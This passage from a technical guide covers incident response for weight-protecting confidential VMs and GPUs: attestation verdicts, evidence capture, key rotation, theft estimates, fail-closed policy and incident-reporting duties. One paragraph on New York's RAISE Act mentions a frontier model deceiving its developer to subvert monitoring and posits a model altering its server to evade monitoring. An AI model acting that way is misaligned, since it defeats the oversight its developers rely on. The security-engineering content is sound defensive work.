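A verifier that answers only "pass" or "fail" makes this sorting harder. Voit, Birkholz and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions*, propose a more detailed format, known as AR4SI. The verifier can make up to eight claims about a machine, covering matters such as its hardware, configuration and running programs. Each claim has a number that falls into one of four tiers:

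| Tier | Standard values | Examples | Company's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1, 0 and 1 | Verifier malfunction (−1), insufficient evidence (0), elements the verifier can't evaluate (1) | Check not completed |
| Affirming | 2 to 31 | Only approved programs have loaded (2) | No action |
| Warning | 32 to 95 | Genuine hardware with known vulnerabilities (32) | Known flaw not yet patched |
| Warning | 32 to 95 | Unrecognized code in memory (33) | Expected change if records match, otherwise unexplained mismatch |
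| Contraindicated | 96 to 127 | Configuration with unacceptable vulnerabilities (96) | Known flaw, with no grace period |
| Contraindicated | 96 to 127 | Hardware the verifier should recognize but doesn't (97), failed cryptographic validation (99) | Unexplained mismatch |

The draft allows a relying party that doesn't understand a claim to act on its tier alone. Relying on the tier would be a mistake here, because known vulnerabilities and unrecognized code both fall in the warning tier. A broker that treated them alike would either stop the fleet for every minor advisory or keep serving from a machine that runs unknown code.

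The value 1 can mean that the verifier understands only part of a composite machine's evidence. But if a server received a full verdict at 9:00 and a 1 at 9:15, its evidence has changed, and the company should treat the change as a mismatch.

Each claim has only one value. If a server has loaded both a program with a known bug and an unrecognized program, the verifier has to choose between 32 and 33, and the draft doesn't rank them. The company should therefore look at the raw evidence before accepting a mild verdict. The draft is still a work in progress, and the latest version found, from May 2026, was set to expire on 19 November 2026. For now, the company would have to translate Intel's and NVIDIA's own fields into these values.

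### Saving evidence before the memory disappears

Stopping a confidential VM destroys its memory, which may hold the only trace of an intruder. Copying the memory from the host first, as an investigator could on an ordinary server, would yield only ciphertext. A copy made inside the guest would contain the weights, keys and customers' audio, and an intruder who controlled the kernel could falsify it. NVIDIA's acceptance tests require attempts to dump memory to fail, or to go through emergency access that doesn't expose the model or key. According to NVIDIA, firewalls block developer tools such as Nsight Systems in confidential mode, so investigators can't use these tools to examine the GPU.

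Pausing the VM gains little. Its memory stays encrypted, so nobody outside can examine it, and the weights stay loaded on a machine the operator can resume at any time.

The company should instead spend the two minutes before shutdown collecting what it can get from outside the guest:

- a final signed report from the processor and every GPU, with a new nonce;
- the broker's and router's logs for that replica, and its record of key releases;
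- network records showing how much data left the server and where it went;
- the operator's records of logins, configuration changes and physical access.

After the VM stops, the company can take a snapshot of its disk. The team should examine the copy on an isolated machine, with a sample model in place of the real weights.

Most of the useful evidence has to exist before the incident. The EU's code of practice, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, warns that relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a provider learns of an incident. A guest that sends its security logs to the company every few seconds gives an investigator much more evidence than one that keeps them in memory.

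The operator should block the replica's outgoing connections as soon as the router has removed it, because a fast link can transfer the whole model out in under two minutes. Only the route for the final report should stay open.

### Ending the exposure

The shutdown command has to come from outside the VM, through the cloud's console or API, because an intruder inside could ignore a command issued there. Once the VM has actually stopped, its memory is unreadable. Automatic restart should be off so that the VM doesn't come back up before anyone has examined it.

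The company can't prove remotely that a VM has stopped. It can keep sending challenges to the old replica, and a reply signed with the replica's private key would show that the VM, or a thief with a copy of its key, is still active. Silence is weaker evidence that the VM has stopped, because the operator could be blocking the replies.

The GPU needs its own step because its memory is separate. According to NVIDIA, a function-level reset, which restarts a single device, also scrubs the GPU. The next customer can't start a protected session without this reset, but the company should still request it immediately because the weights may otherwise stay in GPU memory until someone next uses the device.

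If the GPU produced the unexplained mismatch, the company can't rely on that GPU's firmware to scrub the memory. The operator should remove the GPU from service and keep it under guard. On a server with several connected GPUs, the operator should reset all of them, because NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode lets programs give one GPU access to another's memory.

Switching off the GPU's ready state is a poor substitute for resetting the GPU. It stops the driver from loading, but it may not scrub the GPU, since NVIDIA describes scrubbing as an effect of the reset. An intruder in the guest could also interfere with the command that switches the ready state off.

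The company also has to revoke the certificate that identified the replica to the router and to customers, because someone who copied the private key could impersonate the replica and receive new audio. Some programs check revocation lists rarely or not at all, so the router and any customer proxies should delete the replica's public key. The company also needs to replace storage passwords and access tokens that were in the guest.

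Disabling the model key is the most disruptive step because all 200 servers may use the same key. If they do, they would keep running, but none could restart. For an expected change or a failed verifier, the company leaves the key enabled. For an unexplained mismatch inside the guest, it has to assume an intruder copied the key, so it should replace the key. If the other servers are healthy, the company can prepare a new encrypted copy of the model before it disables the old key.

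### What a new key protects

A new key protects only the copies that the company encrypts with it. With envelope encryption, changing the key in a key-management service may replace only the outer key, which encrypts the inner key, and the inner key still decrypts the same weights file. After a possible theft, the company has to create a new inner key, re-encrypt the weights with it, distribute the new file and delete the old copies.

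| What the thief has | Effect of a new key |
|---|---|
| The encrypted file | The thief still can't read it, provided the old key stays secret |
| The old inner key | The weights stay safe if the company replaces every old file before the thief gets one |
| The encrypted file and its inner key | None, because the thief can decrypt that file |
| The decrypted weights | None |

Nothing in the procedure can take back weights that have already been decrypted, so the company has to treat an unexplained mismatch as a possible theft until it finds evidence to the contrary, even if the server works perfectly after a restart.

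### Estimating what could have left

A theft assessment starts with the period in which someone could have copied the weights. This period runs from the last check that would have revealed the change until the server lost its network connection or stopped. With the company's settings, it lasts at most 17 minutes and 10 seconds if the change is visible in the evidence. An intruder who left no trace at first may have had longer.

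The speed of the outgoing connection limits how much could have left over the network:

`most data = connection speed × time`

| Limit on outgoing traffic | Most data in 1,030 seconds | Share of a 100-gigabyte model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 1,288 GB | Almost 13 full copies |
| 1 gigabit per second | 129 GB | 1.3 copies |
| 100 megabits per second | 12.9 GB | 13 percent |

A transfer smaller than the model doesn't rule out theft. If the weights use 16 bits each, an intruder could reduce them to 4 bits, with some loss of quality, and shrink the file to 25 gigabytes. The 100-megabit limit would still have stopped the transfer about halfway. Transcripts need little bandwidth, so a speech service can run under a limit that low.

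These figures don't cover a thief with physical access or a dishonest operator who bypasses the network. If the operator is a suspect, its own traffic records can't be trusted to rule out a compromise. The company would need records from a source the operator doesn't control, such as a router the company runs itself.

If the assessment remains inconclusive, the company should act as though someone has stolen the weights. It should tell the data owner, replace the key, look for copies of the model for sale or in use elsewhere, and have its lawyers check the reporting deadlines.

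### Failing closed or serving through a grace period

Failing closed, which means stopping the model when a check returns no result, is the safer default for protecting the weights. The operator can interrupt most checks, so any rule that keeps the model running without a result gives a dishonest operator more time to steal them. The outage caused by failing closed ends when the checks work again, whereas theft of the weights is permanent.

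The case for a grace period is that most failures aren't attacks. Without one, a fault at Intel or NVIDIA causes an outage for every customer. Intel says that owners may need to accept an outdated patch status, "within well-defined limits", to keep a business running. An outage can also lead people to use something less secure, such as an ordinary transcription service for confidential recordings.

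The balance changes when people's safety depends on the model. If an ambulance service uses the company's model to transcribe emergency calls, stopping every server because of an expired certificate could delay an ambulance, which is worse than a small chance that someone steals a speech model. But keeping the servers running might be unacceptable for a model whose weights could help someone build a weapon. Patients benefit from continued service, but it may also expose their recordings to an unverified machine.

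The best approach is to avoid facing this choice during an incident. The ambulance service could keep human call-takers ready to work without transcripts, or use a smaller model whose weights matter less. The company could keep spare servers with another type of processor, so that one vendor's recovery doesn't affect them all. A second verifier also helps. If each verifier were down 0.1 percent of the time, independently, each would be down for almost nine hours a year, but both would be down together for only about 32 seconds. Real verifiers are less independent because they rely on the same vendors' collateral.

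If a service still needs an exception, the model owner and the organization responsible for safety should sign it in advance. It should apply only to incomplete checks and known flaws, cover a fixed number of servers and end at a fixed time. Meanwhile, the company can withhold new keys, block all outgoing traffic except transcripts, and accept only emergency calls. Voit and colleagues similarly describe relying parties that restrict a connection, for example with rate limits.

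An unexplained mismatch should never qualify. An intruder may control the machine, in which case even its transcripts could be false. An emergency service needs to use its fallback at that point.

### When suspected access to weights must be reported

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". Under both laws, unauthorized access to model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury (Mayer Brown, 2025, for California; New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, for New York). As worded, neither law requires developers to report a weight theft that has injured nobody, unless the incident fits another part of the definition.

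Signatories to the EU's code of practice must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A theft of model weights would most naturally fall under that rule.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is weight access alone enough? | No, it must result in death or bodily injury | No, it must result in death or bodily injury | Yes, if it is a serious cybersecurity breach |
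| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 5 days |
| Urgent cases | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours for the same risk | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |

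The California deadline comes from Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes how much shorter New York's deadline is. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

In both states, the 24-hour reports go to an appropriate authority, which may be the police. The rule applies only to incidents that already meet the definition, so an owner who expects a thief to hurt someone may not yet have a formal duty to report under these laws, but would still have strong reason to call the authorities.

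New York's definition also includes a frontier model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This part requires no injury. If investigators found that the model itself had altered its server to evade monitoring, the developer might have to report it.

The incident-reporting commitments in the EU code's Safety and Security Chapter apply only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and New York's threshold for a frontier model is 10^26. A specialized speech model would probably fall outside these rules, but contracts and data-protection law may still require the company to notify customers.

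Following the Code of Practice is voluntary, and providers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that for critical infrastructure, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the disruption is enough. An owner would be wise to treat suspected theft the same way. A rejected attestation report alone doesn't establish a breach, but the owner should record when the evidence first makes one reasonably likely.

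Suppose a large developer is subject to all three sets of rules. It finds an unexplained mismatch at 9:15 on Monday, 1 March 2027. At 14:00 on Tuesday, network records indicate that theft is reasonably likely. At 10:00 on Thursday, the developer learns that the theft has led to someone's injury.

- Under the EU code, five days from Tuesday's finding end at 14:00 on Sunday, 7 March. A cautious developer would count from Monday's mismatch and report by 9:15 on Saturday.
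- In New York, the 72 hours start with Thursday's discovery and end at 10:00 on Sunday.
- In California, the 15 days also start on Thursday and end on 19 March.

For the first report, New York asks only for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The report can be amended later and is exempt from the state's public-records law. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

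The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what an incident report under the EU code should include: the timeline, harm, affected parties, chain of events, the model's involvement, corrective actions and root cause. Updates are due every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days of resolution. The code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason to delay.

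### Case one: a fleet turns out of date overnight

At 2:00, Intel publishes a new patch level, and its verification service applies it immediately. By 2:15, all 200 of the speech company's servers have the status `OutOfDate`. The on-call engineer receives the alerts as one incident.

The engineer compares the evidence with that from the previous check. On 199 servers, the measurements and patch dates are the same, but the status and the list of advisories have changed. These servers have a known flaw, so they may run until 6:00 under the four-hour rule. The broker stops releasing keys to machines at the old patch level, which prevents the autoscaler from adding more of them.

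Replica 88 is also out of date, but its GPU reports a driver that isn't in any change record, so the engineer cuts it off and treats it as an unexplained mismatch. If the company had applied the four-hour rule to the whole fleet without comparing each server's evidence, replica 88 would have stayed in service.

By 3:10, the security lead has read the advisories. What happens next depends on the flaw.

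If the flaw only lets the host crash a VM, two people sign a policy revision that accepts the old patch level for seven days when releasing new keys and for 30 days when renewing leases. Key releases resume, no customer notices an outage, and the operator starts patching.

If the flaw lets the host read a VM's memory, the policy allows no grace period. The company stops 160 servers but keeps 40 running under the exception for emergency calls. The new BIOS is ready, and the operator patches ten of the stopped servers every 45 minutes. As each batch returns, ten of the old servers stop:

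`(40 + 30 + 20 + 10) × 0.75 hours = 75 machine-hours`

The last old server stops after three hours. Keeping all the unpatched servers running until their turn would have meant 1,425 machine-hours of exposure. If the BIOS weren't ready, the exception would expire and the ambulance service would have to use its fallback.

In this second scenario, the company also needs a theft assessment, even after it patches the servers. A dishonest host could have exploited the flaw before Intel disclosed it.

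### Case two: one replica with an unknown measurement

Replica 42 passes its attestation check at 9:00. At 9:15:10, the verifier rejects it because RTMR3, which should contain only zeros, contains a hash beginning 5b1c. Software inside the guest must have extended the register, but no approved program does that.

| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| 9:15:10 | The broker blocks the machine and cancels its lease, and the router cuts off its requests |
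| 9:15:20 | The broker sends a new nonce, and the signed reply contains the same unknown value |
| 9:15:40 | The operator blocks the replica's outgoing traffic |
| 9:17:10 | The operator stops the VM from the cloud console, with automatic restart off |
| 9:25 | The provider confirms that it has reset the GPU |

The other 199 replicas use the same image and still report zeros, and there is no change record. An intruder would have little reason to extend the register, so the cause may be a forgotten diagnostic tool, but that is only a guess.

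The router's records show that replica 42 sent 40 gigabytes to an unfamiliar address after 9:00. It normally sends about 0.2 gigabytes in that time. The transfer was more than large enough to hold a 4-bit version of the 100-gigabyte model, though not a complete copy at full precision. The company treats the weights as stolen. It encrypts the model with a new inner key, reloads the other servers from the new file, disables the old key and notifies the customers whose audio passed through the replica. It also looks for the flaw that let the intruder in, since the other servers presumably have the same one.

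Suppose instead that outgoing traffic had been normal, and the disk snapshot contained a diagnostic tool that extends RTMR3 after a rare GPU error. If the company could trigger that error on a test server and get exactly the same hash, it would have a credible explanation. It should then remove the tool from the next image. Approving 5b1c would be quicker, but it would also let through any program that could reproduce the same entry.

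### Conditions for returning to service

The conditions depend on the cause:

| Cause | Before the server returns |
|---|---|
| Check not completed | The verifier works again and the server passes a full check with a new nonce |
| Expected change not yet approved | Two people have signed a policy revision that covers the complete new state |
| Known flaw not yet patched | The server has the patch, or a signed exception with an end date covers it |
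| Unexplained mismatch | The company has found and reproduced the cause, corrected it and completed the theft assessment |

A server that stopped must also restart as a new machine, with a new key pair and certificate, and can't reuse an old verdict. Voit and colleagues specify that when trust depends on a continuous connection, a reboot that breaks the connection should clear all earlier claims. The GPU should become ready only through attestation. In NVIDIA's preview design for confidential containers, the attestation agent sets the GPU to ready automatically.

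After an unexplained mismatch, the company first repeats its acceptance and refusal tests on the server with the sample key and model. If the company has replaced the production key, it should confirm that the old key no longer works and keep the audit record. The security lead and key custodian then remove the block together.

If nobody can explain the mismatch, the company keeps the processor and GPU on its blocked list, even if they now pass every check, and leaves the theft assessment open. It can run a new VM from a freshly built image on another host.
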